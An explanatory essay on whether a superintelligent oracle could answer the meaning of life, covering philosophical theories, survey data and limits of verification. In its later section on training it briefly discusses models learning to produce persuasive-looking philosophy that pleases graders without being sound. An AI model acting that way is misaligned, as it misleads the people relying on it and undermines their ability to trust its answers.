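# Asking a superintelligence for the meaning of life, and whether we could understand or check its answer

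## What it means to put such a question to a machine

Whether a superintelligent machine could tell people the meaning of life depends partly on philosophy and partly on the limits of human knowledge. Someone has to settle what the question means, and a machine has to find an answer. People then have to decide whether to believe an answer they may be unable to check or even understand. The meaning of life makes a good test case because nearly everyone has wondered about it, and there is no agreed answer to compare with a machine's.

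Anyone can ask a chatbot for the meaning of life and get a fluent reply within seconds. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to predict what comes next in a text by training on enormous amounts of writing, including a great deal of philosophy. According to *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), every current model contains a facsimile of the world's philosophical literature in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

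Fluency proves little, though. *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a small model's reply that the meaning of life is "a personal thing", perhaps finding one's own purpose or being present in the moment. The same set of samples includes the model's claim to love food. No language model has ever eaten anything, yet that claim reads as smoothly as the sentences about life.

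Newer and larger models have sat a more formal version of the test. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models from six laboratories a survey of 42 questions, ten times over. One question asked what makes a human life meaningful or purposeful and offered nine options, among them pleasure, belonging, achievement, service to something greater than oneself, and the view that life has no inherent purpose. On a neighbouring question all eight models chose the option that life is worthwhile and deserves affirmation. That might look like a verdict, but the models learned from overlapping text and went through similar training, so eight matching replies fall well short of eight independent witnesses. The replies also move. When the researchers put a 171-word passage on mindfulness and boundless care in front of the survey, the models chose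 achievement as the purpose of life less often. (People's answers shift with mood and company too, which is one reason why nobody treats an opinion poll as settling the matter.)

The difficulty is whether a machine's answer is true, whether anyone could tell that it is, and whether anyone could understand it. A far more capable machine might be more likely to find a true answer, but that answer could also be harder for people to check or understand.

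### The basic terms

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Chess programs already beat every grandmaster, but they can do nothing else; a superintelligence would also outperform doctors, lawyers and novelists at their work. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, trace a similar definition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) instead cites a definition that requires a system to outperform every human on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and the scientist Hector Zenil, in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), requires flawless abstraction and prediction.

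Whether the answer would need checking depends on how superintelligence is defined. A machine that was flawless at a task would need no checking on that task, whereas one that merely outperforms people can still be wrong. The phrase "almost every task" also allows for exceptions, and philosophy could be one. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, researchers quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, deny that humans and machines can be ranked on a single scale. They argue that present systems far exceed people at some tasks and fail at others that any child can manage.

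No existing system is generally recognized as a superintelligence. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It scored 99.9 percent on a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments with special supporting software, and 62.7 percent with neutral software; Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that outside researchers doubt whether it has even human-level general intelligence. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of November OpenAI's leaders still wrote of superintelligence as a future possibility, saying they would rather never build it than lose control of it.

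An oracle is a system that people use only to answer questions and that does not act in the world. A route planner that gives directions but leaves the steering to the driver is a simple example. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) imagine a far more powerful oracle, which answers every question correctly but never explains why. It can supply a vaccine against a new virus or a proof of a long-open conjecture. They think that people should use its answers, but that a world that relied on it would be missing something, because nobody could explain why the vaccine works or carry on if the oracle disappeared.

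Ground truth is an independently known correct answer against which people can score other answers. When visitors to a village fair guess the weight of a pumpkin, the ground truth is its weight on the scales. AI researchers usually grade models in a similar way, with an answer key. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that this method is becoming unworkable even in mathematics, because people are losing the ability to write hard enough questions or to confirm the answers. A model can propose its own key, but people would still need some way to test it. For the meaning of life, people have never had an independently known answer to use as a key.

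Verifying an answer means establishing that it is correct, with or without understanding why. Trying a friend's suggested combination on a bicycle lock shows whether it is right, however the friend arrived at it. Understanding an answer is harder, because it means grasping why the answer is true well enough to explain it and apply it to new cases. A cook can bake bread by following a recipe, but one who understands why dough rises can also rescue a loaf in a cold kitchen. Feeling that one understands something is a poor guide to whether one does. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a study of university mathematics, describes students who sincerely report that they follow an argument but cannot use it, and some who can recite a definition but do nothing with it.

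Testimony is believing something because a trusted source says so, which is how most people know their own date of birth. Heidari and Mohseni point out that testimony can pass on knowledge, but understanding requires grasping something for oneself. They also answer the objection that everyone already depends on experts. When a patient trusts a doctor, the doctor understands the matter and can be questioned and held to account by others. If nobody understands an oracle's answer, there is no such person to question.

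### Three ways for an answer to fail

A machine's reply about the meaning of life could fail people in three ways, which discussions often conflate. The machine may have no true answer, because it made a mistake or because there is none to find. It may have a true answer that people cannot verify, or one that they cannot understand.

The last of these is the most common in science fiction. Horgan (2026), in *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?*, collects examples from novels, films and physicists' speculations, and finds that they commonly assume a superintelligence would go beyond what human minds can follow. In the film *Her*, a program leaves the man who loves her because she has outgrown him. Horgan himself has a bleaker suspicion, that even a godlike computer would fail to explain why anything exists at all, because there is no explanation to find. He offers this lightly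 (it goes back to a drug trip in 1981), and it is hardly evidence, but it is a real possibility. The man in *Her* is too slow to understand something that a faster mind can, whereas if Horgan is right, more intelligence would not help.

Someone who receives ten pages of baffling prose from a machine cannot tell by reading them whether they are deep or empty. The difference matters because a deep answer takes patience and a good teacher to understand, while an empty one is a reason to ask a better question or give up. If the answer is clear but nobody can confirm it, people need a way to check it, and neither teaching nor rephrasing the question will help.

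Marro and colleagues had to separate such cases when they designed a contest in which language models set each other mathematical problems and attack each other's solutions. A critic can object that an answer contains a specific error, that the question itself is defective (because it has two incompatible readings, say), or that the answer is too obscure to check with reasonable effort. If the objection to the question is upheld, the organisers drop the question and nobody scores. If the answer is wrong or too obscure, the model that gave it loses. This rule is sensible for ranking models, which ought to show their work, but it would be a poor rule for people seeking the truth, because an obscure answer may be correct, and the rule might discard a superintelligence's best answers.

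At school, a pupil who understands why an answer is right can usually check it too. Elsewhere, a person may be able to do only one of the two.

| | People can follow the reasons | People cannot follow the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **People can verify it** | A lamp is dead because the fuse has blown; a new fuse brings it back | Lithium works as a treatment, as trials show, though its mechanism is not fully clear |
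| **People cannot verify it** | A great-grandmother emigrated to escape a bad marriage, according to a family story with no surviving letters | Share prices will triple in fifty years, according to a formula that the investor cannot read |

Heidari and Mohseni give the example of lithium, along with general anaesthesia, which doctors used for more than a century without a complete account of how it works. They would enter such findings in the scientific record as "verified but not yet understood" and give priority to explaining them. In the family story, the listener follows only the reasons offered, which may be wrong, and nobody can understand why a claim is true if it is false. Most of what chatbots now say about the meaning of life is like the family story in that it is agreeable and easy to follow, but nobody can confirm it.

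People can rely on lithium as a medicine before they understand how it works, because a trial can count who recovers. There is no obvious equivalent test for a superintelligence's answer about the purpose of human life. *Ascertaining Learning* observes that a student can confirm a result she could never have produced, but only when the check is a limited task. For open-ended work, such as modelling an ill-defined problem or judging a research-level argument, no limited check exists, and verifying the answer takes nearly the same competence as finding it.

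### The answer and the reasons for it

People can also understand an answer without knowing why it is true. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a plane, and he conjectured an upper limit. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements that exceed that limit. A schoolchild can understand this result, but the proof is much harder to follow. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) recounts that the model used class field towers, a part of algebraic number theory that mathematicians had developed for quite different purposes. Nine mathematicians verified the argument and translated it into human mathematical language, and experts had to discuss and simplify it before their field could absorb it.

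Only a few people can understand those reasons, which is normal for advanced mathematics and no great cause for alarm. It would be troubling if the nine mathematicians couldn't understand them either, even though everyone would still know what the machine had concluded.

An unintelligible answer is stranger, because people cannot even understand its conclusion. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish two kinds of idea. Humans would probably never have come up with the first kind, but can understand it once they hear it. The second kind, if it exists, would depend on distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. Researchers might locate such a distinction inside a model, measure when it is active and record what changes when they interfere with it, and still be unable to say what it is about. Pierucci and colleagues say it is an open empirical question whether trained models contain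 any such distinctions.

Suppose a superintelligence concludes that human beings exist to care for one another, but its supporting argument would take a thousand years to read. People would still know what it was telling them to do and could try living by it on trust. If its conclusion instead contained an indispensable term that no human could learn to use, trust would not help, because people would have nothing definite to believe. They could repeat the sentence, and perhaps have excellent grounds for thinking it expresses a truth, without knowing which truth it expresses.

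### The stages an answer passes through

Any such answer goes through five stages: someone asks the question, the machine searches for an answer, it puts what it has found into words, people check the result, and they accept or reject it. Problems can arise at any stage and pass unnoticed into later ones.

A mistake can enter before the machine has done anything. Heidari and Mohseni note that even with a perfect oracle, someone must decide what to ask. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligence would be difficult to instruct sensibly, whether or not it wanted to obey. "What is the meaning of life?" may concern one person's life or the point of humanity as a whole. If the machine chose one reading without saying so, it could correctly answer a question that nobody had meant to ask. Later stages offer little protection against this. Park,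 who wants machines to state their important claims in a form that software can check, concedes that a valid proof may still answer a badly specified question.

Putting the answer into words adds a separate risk, because people see the words but not the search behind them. A true finding can lose its meaning when it is put into English, and a bad one can seem more plausible. As Park puts it, "fluency is not transparency", since ordinary language can make an argument persuasive without making it valid. Anyone checking the answer must therefore establish both that the words are true and that they report what the machine found.

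Heidari and Mohseni give a reason to doubt that acceptance is a formality. They argue that even an AI that perfectly predicted what people value would not settle what people should pursue, because communities form their values by deliberating about them. They compare this to an election whose winner a machine could forecast with certainty. The forecast would not replace the vote, since the result gets its authority from the voting. The weight of a pumpkin, by contrast, does not depend on what the visitors decide. It is far from clear whether the meaning of life is more like the election or the pumpkin's weight, and if it is more like the election, no oracle could settle it alone.

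## What the question about life's meaning asks

In Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, hyper-intelligent beings build a computer, Deep Thought, to answer the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything. Its answer is 42. Deep Thought tells its builders that they can't understand the answer because they never knew what they were asking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* retells the story to introduce a suspicion many philosophers once shared, that the question may be so confused that 42 is as good an answer as any.

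Sheckley (1953) had already imagined a machine with similar trouble in *Ask a Foolish Question*. A vanished race has left Answerer, which knows everything, on a planet for less sophisticated visitors to consult. One visitor, whose people have gathered a substance called purple since the dawn of time, asks what the gathering is for. Answerer knows, but the explanation is part of a larger one that the visitor hasn't asked about, so it tells him that his question has no meaning. Lingman, an old biologist who has spent his life searching for Answerer, asks what life is and gets much the same reply. He dies there without an answer. The story ends with the line "In order to ask a question you must already know most of the answer," which Answerer's builders had known and forgotten.

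Answerer's builders are partly to blame. Lingman compares his position to that of someone who asks why he was born under Scorpio. Nobody can answer that in terms of the zodiac, because the zodiac had nothing to do with his birth. But an astronomer could explain this and ask what he had hoped to learn. Answerer's builders gave it no way to do either. The builders of a real oracle could avoid that mistake, since chatbots can already ask users what they mean.

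The closing rule is also too strong, because an asker needs to know only what would count as an answer, which is much less than knowing most of it. Someone who asks where her keys are may have no idea where they are, but she knows the answer is a place where she can look. Paul Erdős knew exactly what would settle his question about unit distances and still guessed the answer wrong. With the meaning of life, even knowing what would count as an answer is hard, because both "meaning" and "life" can be taken in several ways.

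### Whose life, and what kind of meaning

Philosophers who write about meaning *in* life want to know what makes one person's life meaningful. The meaning *of* life, in the narrow sense, is the purpose, if any, of humanity as a whole. A nurse might lead a deeply meaningful life even if humanity has no purpose. It is also possible that humanity has a purpose to which some people contribute nothing.

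The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007) reports that a large majority of contemporary analytic philosophers (those in the mainly English-language tradition that emphasizes definition and explicit argument) write about meaning in individual lives, and comparatively few write about the point of humanity. People outside philosophy often ask a broader question. They may want to know what the point of all living things is, or why there is a universe.

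The word "the" also causes trouble, because it seems to imply one meaning for everybody. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sensibly answers that if the meaning of life is being fulfilled, that meaning would be the same for everyone, even though one person finds fulfilment in her career and another in his garden.

Meaning is also different from happiness. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give its users a lifetime of pleasant illusions. A life in the machine could be very happy, but few philosophers consider it a promising example of a meaningful life. In a 2020 poll by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, about 77 percent of philosophers said they would refuse to enter and 13 percent said they would accept (*Survey Results*). Some of those who refused may have had other reasons, such as not wanting to abandon their families. Meaning differs from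 moral goodness too, since a person can apparently add meaning to her life by becoming an excellent dancer. A superintelligence that explained how to be happy or good might therefore give useful advice without answering the question about meaning.

Philosophers who distinguish meaning from happiness and goodness still disagree about whether "meaning" refers to one property or several. On the cluster view, it covers a family of overlapping ideas, mainly purpose (a life directed at some goal), significance (a life that matters or makes a difference) and making sense (a life whose parts fit together, perhaps as a story). Others think nearly all talk of a meaningful life is about a single property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several candidates, including making a contribution and transcending one's limits. Some would reduce all of it to making sense, or intelligibility.

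A woman might spend thirty years compiling a dictionary of a dying language, only for a fire to destroy the sole manuscript before anyone reads it. Her work had a purpose, and her life forms a coherent story, but the dictionary made no difference to anyone. On the cluster view, those three facts may be all there is to report, and asking whether the work was *really* meaningful adds nothing. If meaning is contribution, the question has a definite answer, and it's probably no. An oracle that answered only "yes" or "no" would therefore take a side in the dispute without saying so.

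### Four kinds of theory

Even philosophers who agree on what the word means disagree about what, if anything, gives a life meaning.

Supernaturalists hold that meaning depends on God or on an immortal soul. In the oldest Western version, a person's life has meaning only so far as she fulfils a purpose that God has given her. The most influential argument for this starts from objective value, which is value that does not depend on what anyone wants or thinks. On this argument, animal pleasure could exist without God, but a moral code that binds everyone could not, and a life without such higher standards would be senseless. Critics reply that the lives of Albert Einstein, Nelson Mandela and Pablo Picasso seem meaningful even if we suppose there is no God. Many religious philosophers accept this and now tend to defend the milder claim that God would make a greater or deeper meaning possible.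 Supernaturalism, in either form, is a claim about what meaning requires, so a person can accept it without believing in God. Albert Camus did, and therefore held that life lacks meaning.

Subjectivists hold that a life gets its meaning from the attitudes of the person living it. In Harry Frankfurt's influential version, a person's life is meaningful to the extent that she cares about or loves something. The view is appealing because everyone already accepts that people care about things, whereas it is hard to say what a value independent of every mind would be or where it would come from. But people can care about anything. Philosophers' examples include a man devoted to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head and a woman who perfects her long-distance spitting. If caring is enough, these projects give a life as much meaning as raising a child or curing a disease. Some subjectivists accept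 that result. Others require the right kind of caring, or appeal to what a whole community values, although a community could presumably value such projects too.

Objectivists hold that some activities are worthwhile in themselves and that a meaningful life has to connect with them. This explains why helping others, discovering things and creating art strike nearly everyone as meaningful while trimming toenails does not. It also allows for mistakes, since a person can devote herself to something and later realize that it was never worthwhile. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the awkward case of an autistic man who is fascinated by pipes, though he is not a plumber. Pipes give him goals, enjoyment and a coherent way of life. An objectivist who finds nothing valuable in an interest in pipes seems to have to say that it adds no meaning to his life, which sounds like a prejudice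 about hobbies.

Susan Wolf's hybrid theory combines the subjective and objective views, holding that "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness." A bored doctor would lack the first, and an enthusiastic spitter the second. The theory still needs an account of which things are objectively attractive. Objectivists have proposed many, based on creativity, virtue, good consequences and the exceptional use of reason, among others, but have not agreed on one.

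Nihilists think that no life has meaning. One common argument draws on J. L. Mackie, who held that people making value judgments claim to describe objective values, and that such values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe. If people make the same kind of claim when they call a life meaningful, and there are no objective values, then the claim is false of every life. A subjectivist can deny that calling a life meaningful involves a claim about objective values. A father who says that his daughters give his life meaning may be describing what he cares about most, and he can be right about that even if there are no objective values.

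Philosophers in this debate often test theories against cases such as Mandela and the man with 3,732 hairs. That is reasonable when there is nothing better, but their verdicts on these cases are human judgments, and a superintelligence might conclude that some are wrong. Repeating the cases would not be enough to refute it, though it would still need to give people a reason to change their verdicts.

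Professional philosophers disagree about whether the meaning of life is subjective, objective or nonexistent. PhilPapers put the question to them and received 1,725 responses, not counting people who skipped it or said they were unfamiliar with it. Of these respondents, 33.04 percent accepted or leaned towards "subjective", 32.06 percent "objective" and 16.12 percent "nonexistent", while 29.16 percent fell under "other".

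Those shares add up to 110.38 percent because respondents could endorse more than one answer. A philosopher who agreed with Wolf might choose both "subjective" and "objective" and count towards both. The shares who endorsed only one answer are 28.35, 27.59 and 14.90 percent. These add up to exactly 100 with the 29.16 percent for "other", so "other" seems to include the people who chose several answers, and the inclusive figures count them again.

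The question did not specify whether it meant meaning in life or the meaning of life, and it had no separate option for supernaturalism, so two people who chose "objective" may have had very different things in mind. Still, the even split is striking because about 62 percent of the same philosophers accept or lean towards moral realism, roughly the view that there are objective moral facts. Many of them evidently do not go as far as calling the meaning of life objective.

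### One question rewritten as five

Suppose a ferry captain who retired a month ago asks a superintelligent oracle for the meaning of life. Before answering, the oracle could offer him a choice of five more precise questions.

1. *What do people say gives their lives meaning?* A true answer would be a list of sources with the share of people who mention each, in a stated place and at a stated time. The machine would need honest replies from a representative sample. Pew Research Center's *What Makes Life Meaningful?* (2021) drew on an open-ended question to nearly 19,000 adults in 17 advanced economies. Family came first in most of them, and work, material well-being and health also played a key role. Anyone who doubted the machine's list could run another survey. The list would be true even if nihilism were correct, because it records what people find meaningful, and they could all be mistaken.

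2. *Did anyone or anything make humanity for a purpose, and if so, for what purpose?* A true answer would either be "no" or identify the purpose and its source. The machine would need to know how humanity came to exist, whether there is a God and, if there is, what God intended. Ruling out God might not be enough for a "no", since a few philosophers have argued that the universe has a purpose without one.

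3. *What makes any person's life meaningful?* Here a true answer would be a general principle that gave the right verdict on every life, including the dictionary-maker's. It could also be the news that no such principle exists because the sources of meaning are too varied, as some philosophers suspect. The machine would need to know whether value depends on people's attitudes, and no quantity of biographies would tell it that. This is a conceptual question, one with no available ground truth and no agreed method, although arguments can still make progress on it.

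4. *What would make this captain's life more meaningful from now on?* If subjectivism is right, the machine would need facts about him: what he loves, which of his goals he ranks highest, and perhaps a few wishes that he hasn't admitted to himself. A true answer might be that he should restore his father's boat, and the same advice might be false for his neighbour. A machine that knew all of physics and nothing about the captain could not answer. If objectivism is right, it would also need to know which pursuits are worthwhile, and it might have to tell him that the one he loves is not. If the oldest form of supernaturalism is right, it would need to know what God wants of him.

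5. *How do the facts about where people come from, why they suffer and what becomes of them fit together?* A true answer would be a connected account of the world and of people's place in it, more like a book than a sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes philosophers who think that this is what the original question was asking all along, and who regard a worldview as a proposed answer to it. The machine would need to know about the origins of the universe and of human beings, about suffering and death, and about which connections between them matter to someone trying to live well.

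All five answers could be true and have almost nothing in common. The machine could answer the first perfectly and leave the captain no better off, because he already knew that people love their families. He has to recognize which question he is asking, but he does not need to know most of the answer in advance, as Sheckley's rule would require. He may not be able to recognize his question until he has seen some answers. He may also find that he meant none of the five and asked because he misses the river.

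### Whether there is a question at all

Some twentieth-century philosophers argued that "What is the meaning of life?" makes no more sense than "What does the colour red taste like?", because lives and events, unlike words and sentences, do not have meanings. On this view, a person who asks it may be expressing something real, such as awe that anything exists, but an expression of awe is not a question and so has no answer.

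Ludwig Wittgenstein's early book, the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, took the related view that a question exists only if it has an answer that can be put into words, and that the problem of life is solved when it vanishes. In his 1947 essay "The Claims of Philosophy", A. J. Ayer argued that the question of the ultimate purpose of existence has no possible answer, and that people must decide for themselves what to live for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the essay as subjectivist, which is compatible with this argument because Ayer could dismiss the question about humanity and still accept that individuals choose their own purposes.

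If they were right, the best reply a machine could give would clear up a confusion. When a child asks what lies north of the North Pole, a good teacher explains how the word "north" works, because naming a place would be wrong and saying that nobody knows would be misleading. The child then has nothing left to ask. A similar reply about the meaning of life might also be easy to understand, because it would describe how people use their own words rather than remote facts about the universe. But a person's relief would not show that the question was confused, since being talked out of a perfectly good question by a persuasive speaker might feel the same.

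The PhilPapers survey let philosophers respond that a question was too unclear to answer, or that there was no fact of the matter. On the question about the meaning of life, some of the 29.16 percent listed under "other" presumably gave one of these responses.

The usual reply is that people ask for the meaning of many things besides words. A woman who finds her house ransacked may cry, "What is the meaning of this?" She wants to know what happened and how it fits with everything else she knows, and a detective might be able to tell her. A person who asks about the meaning of life may likewise have seen only part of a situation and want the rest explained.

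This reply shows that the question can make sense, but not that it has an answer, because there may be no further story about human existence like the one the detective can tell about the burglary. It does shift the burden of proof to anyone who still wants to dissolve the question, who would have to find the confusion in each of the five versions separately. The survey question contains none, and the captain's question about his own future looks like one that people ask their friends. Dissolving the question is more plausible when it is about humanity's purpose, because it is unclear what could give a species a purpose if nobody made it for one.

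### Nagel's doubt about purposes

Thomas Nagel's essay "The Absurd" raises a different difficulty, which would remain even if the question made sense and the machine answered it correctly. Nagel observes that people take their lives seriously but can also step back and look at them from outside. From there, their aims seem to need justification, and so does any larger aim.

If a superintelligence discovered the purpose of humanity, we could still ask why that purpose matters. A ferry captain crosses the river every day so that his passengers can get to work. They work to support their families, and by raising children they help humanity to continue. Perhaps humanity continues because it has a part in God's plan. The captain can ask why each of these purposes matters, including God's plan.

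Learning what one is for can also be different from learning why one should care. A farmer breeds sheep for their wool. If a sheep could learn this, it would know its purpose but have no new reason to care about wool.

For Nagel, doubt about life's meaning comes from the ability to step back from one's purposes, not from the shortness of human life or the size of the universe. A giant who lived for ever could also step back, and so could have the same doubt as a ferry captain. Nagel also rejects the argument that nothing matters because nobody will care in a million years. If nothing people do now will matter then, he replies, by the same token it does not matter now that it won't. David Benatar, who gives size more weight, uses Nagel's idea of an external standpoint to argue that a life of about seventy-five years has almost no impact on a scale of billions of years and billions of light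 years, so people can have personal and social meaning but never cosmic meaning.

Nozick tried to stop a similar regress with God. He suggested that a finite thing must get its meaning from something else that has meaning. A marriage might get it from the importance of the spouse, and the spouse's importance might come from her work. The chain could end only in something unlimited, which has nothing beyond it to get meaning from. That would explain why the chain stops there, but anyone could still step back and ask why the unlimited thing should matter to him.

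A better reply, and the standard objection to Nozick's argument according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the chain can end sooner. A finite thing might be meaningful in itself or, as Nozick later came to think, might get its meaning from something that is valuable for its own sake without being meaningful. Suppose the captain once pulled a drowning child out of the river. The purpose of the rescue was that the child would live. He can then ask what the child's living was for, but the rescue keeps its value even if he has no answer. His being able to keep asking does not show that every purpose depends on a further one.

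Nagel accepts that everyday justifications come to an end in this way. His doubt is about the whole set of human concerns that makes a rescued child a good place for justification to stop, and the reply does not remove that doubt. The reply does show that "no life has meaning" does not follow from "people can question any purpose". It also suggests that a true answer from the machine need not name a purpose. The answer might instead identify things worth doing for their own sake, some of which the captain may have been doing for years.

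## How a machine could find answers to philosophical questions

A machine can run a survey to find out what people say gives their lives meaning. But it has no obvious source for what makes any person's life meaningful, so it would have to reason its way to an answer, and its builders would have to make it good at that kind of reasoning. They already know how to make machines good at reasoning in mathematics and programming, but their best methods there depend on being able to score the answers.

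### Training with and without a score

A language model learns the vocabulary of philosophy and most of the famous arguments by learning to predict text. But it learns from both good and bad philosophy, and the best prediction of how a bad essay continues is more bad philosophy.

Much of the recent progress in AI reasoning came from further training with scored answers. Suppose the problem is finding the whole number whose cube is 4,913. The model writes a hundred attempts, and a program checks each final answer by cubing it. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the lines of reasoning that ended in 17 more likely. After many problems, the model tends to pick up useful habits, such as checking its own work, without anyone telling it what good reasoning looks like. The check has to take little computation because training uses it constantly, and it has to be accurate because the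 model learns whatever the check rewards.

Now suppose the question is whether a life gets its meaning from the attitudes of the person living it. The model can still easily write a hundred essays, but if forty of them answer yes, no program can check whether that answer is correct and should be rewarded. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call this lack of ground truth the main obstacle to making models better at conceptual questions, which they say include most of ethics and the nature of free will and consciousness.

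Some parts of a conceptual question can still have checkable answers. A mathematician can prove that several requirements for a voting system contradict each other, but no proof shows that those requirements capture what people mean by fairness. Similarly, it is fairly easy to check that simple subjectivism implies that the man devoted to his 3,732 hairs has a meaningful life, but philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to reject subjectivism.

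Developers could ask people to grade the essays instead, as they already do when they train chatbots to be helpful. The model would then learn to write whatever the graders rewarded, including confident prose if they preferred it. Cooper and colleagues worry that training a model to please users could worsen its judgment, and that safety training could make it less willing to question widely accepted ideas, as philosophers must.

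Another possibility is to build an answer key from whatever philosophers have already settled, though they disagree about how much that is. PhilPapers asked philosophers whether there is any philosophical progress. Of the 1,775 who answered, 3.83 percent accepted or leaned towards "none", 46.59 percent "a little", 41.69 percent "a lot" and 9.18 percent "other". Among the 1,110 who answered a question about philosophical knowledge, the share for "a lot" was higher, at 56.22 percent.

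So hardly any philosophers think that their subject makes no progress, though they are judging their own profession and the survey did not define progress. Many may have meant progress in understanding. When PhilPapers asked for the most important aim of philosophy, 55.79 percent chose understanding and 42.18 percent chose truth or knowledge (respondents could choose several). A philosopher who sees a lot of progress might mean that people now understand the questions much better, which would not help anyone who needs a list of correct answers.

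An answer key limited to what philosophers agree on would include few answers to the big questions. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, each of the three main theories of right and wrong action had the support of about a third of respondents. Only about 80 percent accepted that there is a world outside our minds that we can know about. A model trained to agree with the majority would learn what most philosophers thought in 2020, whether or not it was true.

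### Learning to sound right

Wei Dai, a writer who describes himself as self-taught in both AI and philosophy, fears that machines will learn to produce philosophy that only looks good. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares philosophy with hands, which early image generators drew badly, sometimes with six fingers, even when they drew convincing faces. Hands were hard partly because few training pictures showed them clearly. But Wei Dai thought this problem would be easy to solve in the long run, because anyone can spot a bad hand, anatomists understand how hands work, and developers can photograph more of them.

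Good philosophy is also scarce in the training data, which contain plenty of unhelpful writing that is also called philosophy. None of the remedies for badly drawn hands would work here, because nobody can quickly produce much excellent new philosophy or state explicitly what makes it excellent, and a bad argument is much harder to spot than a sixth finger.

Machine-written philosophy impressed readers before machines were thought to be good at philosophy. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of research with language models, describes studies in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, produced texts comparable to those of professional philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, though it adds that such imitations are most convincing to non-specialists. Wei Dai points out that obvious incompetence offers some protection, because people do not rely on a machine they know to be bad at philosophy. The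 danger would grow if machines appeared to improve more than they had, since it might then be hard to talk people out of trusting them.

Wei Dai has described two ways to build a machine that does philosophy properly. In the black-box approach, the builders use the minds of human philosophers as a component without understanding how those minds work. For example, the machine might predict what a group of philosophers would conclude about the meaning of life after a thousand years of discussion. In the white-box approach, the builders work out what people are doing when they do philosophy, well enough to write it down as a procedure, and program the machine to follow it. The two approaches can also be mixed, with a partial understanding guiding how the machine learns from people.

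The black-box approach can use existing philosophers, but someone has to choose which ones. A reader of Wei Dai's essay pointed out that a follower of Jacques Derrida and an analytic philosopher may each deny that the other's work is philosophy. Wei Dai plans to understand both traditions before deciding between them. If there isn't enough time for that, he expects AI developers to follow their own taste and everyone else to hope it turns out well.

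The white-box approach would avoid that choice, but nobody knows how to carry it out. Mathematicians have precise rules for what counts as a proof. Science has at least an idealized formula for predicting new data from old, called Solomonoff induction, although no computer could run it in full. Wei Dai sees nothing comparable for philosophy. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, by contrast, regards philosophy as one more science, with methods no stranger than those of mathematics or biology. If he is right, a machine that excelled at other sciences might need little extra help with philosophy.

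A common reply to Wei Dai is that he has described a general problem with training. Any system trained on human approval has an incentive to produce work that looks good to its graders, whether the work is philosophy or economic policy. On this view, researchers should look for a general way to reward honest and competent work, which would solve the problem for philosophy too. Wei Dai answers that a country can usually recover from a bad economic policy, but a philosophical mistake at the wrong moment might be permanent.

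The reply seems right about the cause of the problem. But a bad economic policy eventually shows up in the unemployment figures, and a machine that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would soon run into trouble, whereas no comparable evidence would expose a false theory of life's meaning if a machine persuaded everyone of it. A general solution that relied on learning from consequences would therefore help least with philosophy, even if the original fault was the same in every subject.

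Wei Dai also suggests a more direct remedy, though only as an idea to try. Developers could train a copy of a model purely to persuade, see how its weights had changed, and subtract that change from the model they wanted to use. Ideally this would remove the rhetorical tricks and leave the reasoning. But good arguments persuade people too, so the subtraction might also remove some of the reasoning.

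### Three routes to a competent machine

The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog makes a more hopeful case in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for the research organization Forethought. The essay gives "maybe 60% odds" that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

That estimate comes with no date and does not cover how likely anyone is to build such machines. It is also about moral questions, and the meaning of life is only partly one of those. Even if machines found the right answers, people might not be able to recognize them. Bentham's Bulldog separately claims that even AIs that miss the right answers to moral questions would probably come closer to them than humans do.

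The main reason for hope is that people already know things they cannot check. Nobody can observe a star that has receded beyond the visible universe, but we have good reason to think it still exists. Evolution made our ancestors clever because cleverness helped them survive and reproduce, and some ability to reason about such stars and about philosophy came as a by-product. If evolution produced this ability without selecting for it, developers who deliberately aim for clear thinking might do better.

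One objection is that some philosophy may require experience. A machine that had never felt pleasure or pain might be unable to see why pleasure is good. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a machine can learn many human intuitions from human writing, and that if consciousness is necessary, people should build conscious machines to do philosophy. The first reply is more practical, but a machine that learns its intuitions from people will also learn their mistakes.

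In the essay's most modest scenario, future chatbots are improved versions of present ones. Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates, and thinks it would be surprising if nobody could ever build one somewhat better than the best human philosophers. But the best human philosophers disagree with one another, so a slightly better machine might leave the captain with much the same choice of theories.

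#### Competence as a by-product

Developers might not need to make any special effort to give a system philosophical ability. They could train it on problems with checkable answers until it is superintelligent. To reach that level, the system would have to develop a general ability to reason, which it could then apply to philosophy, as humans did.

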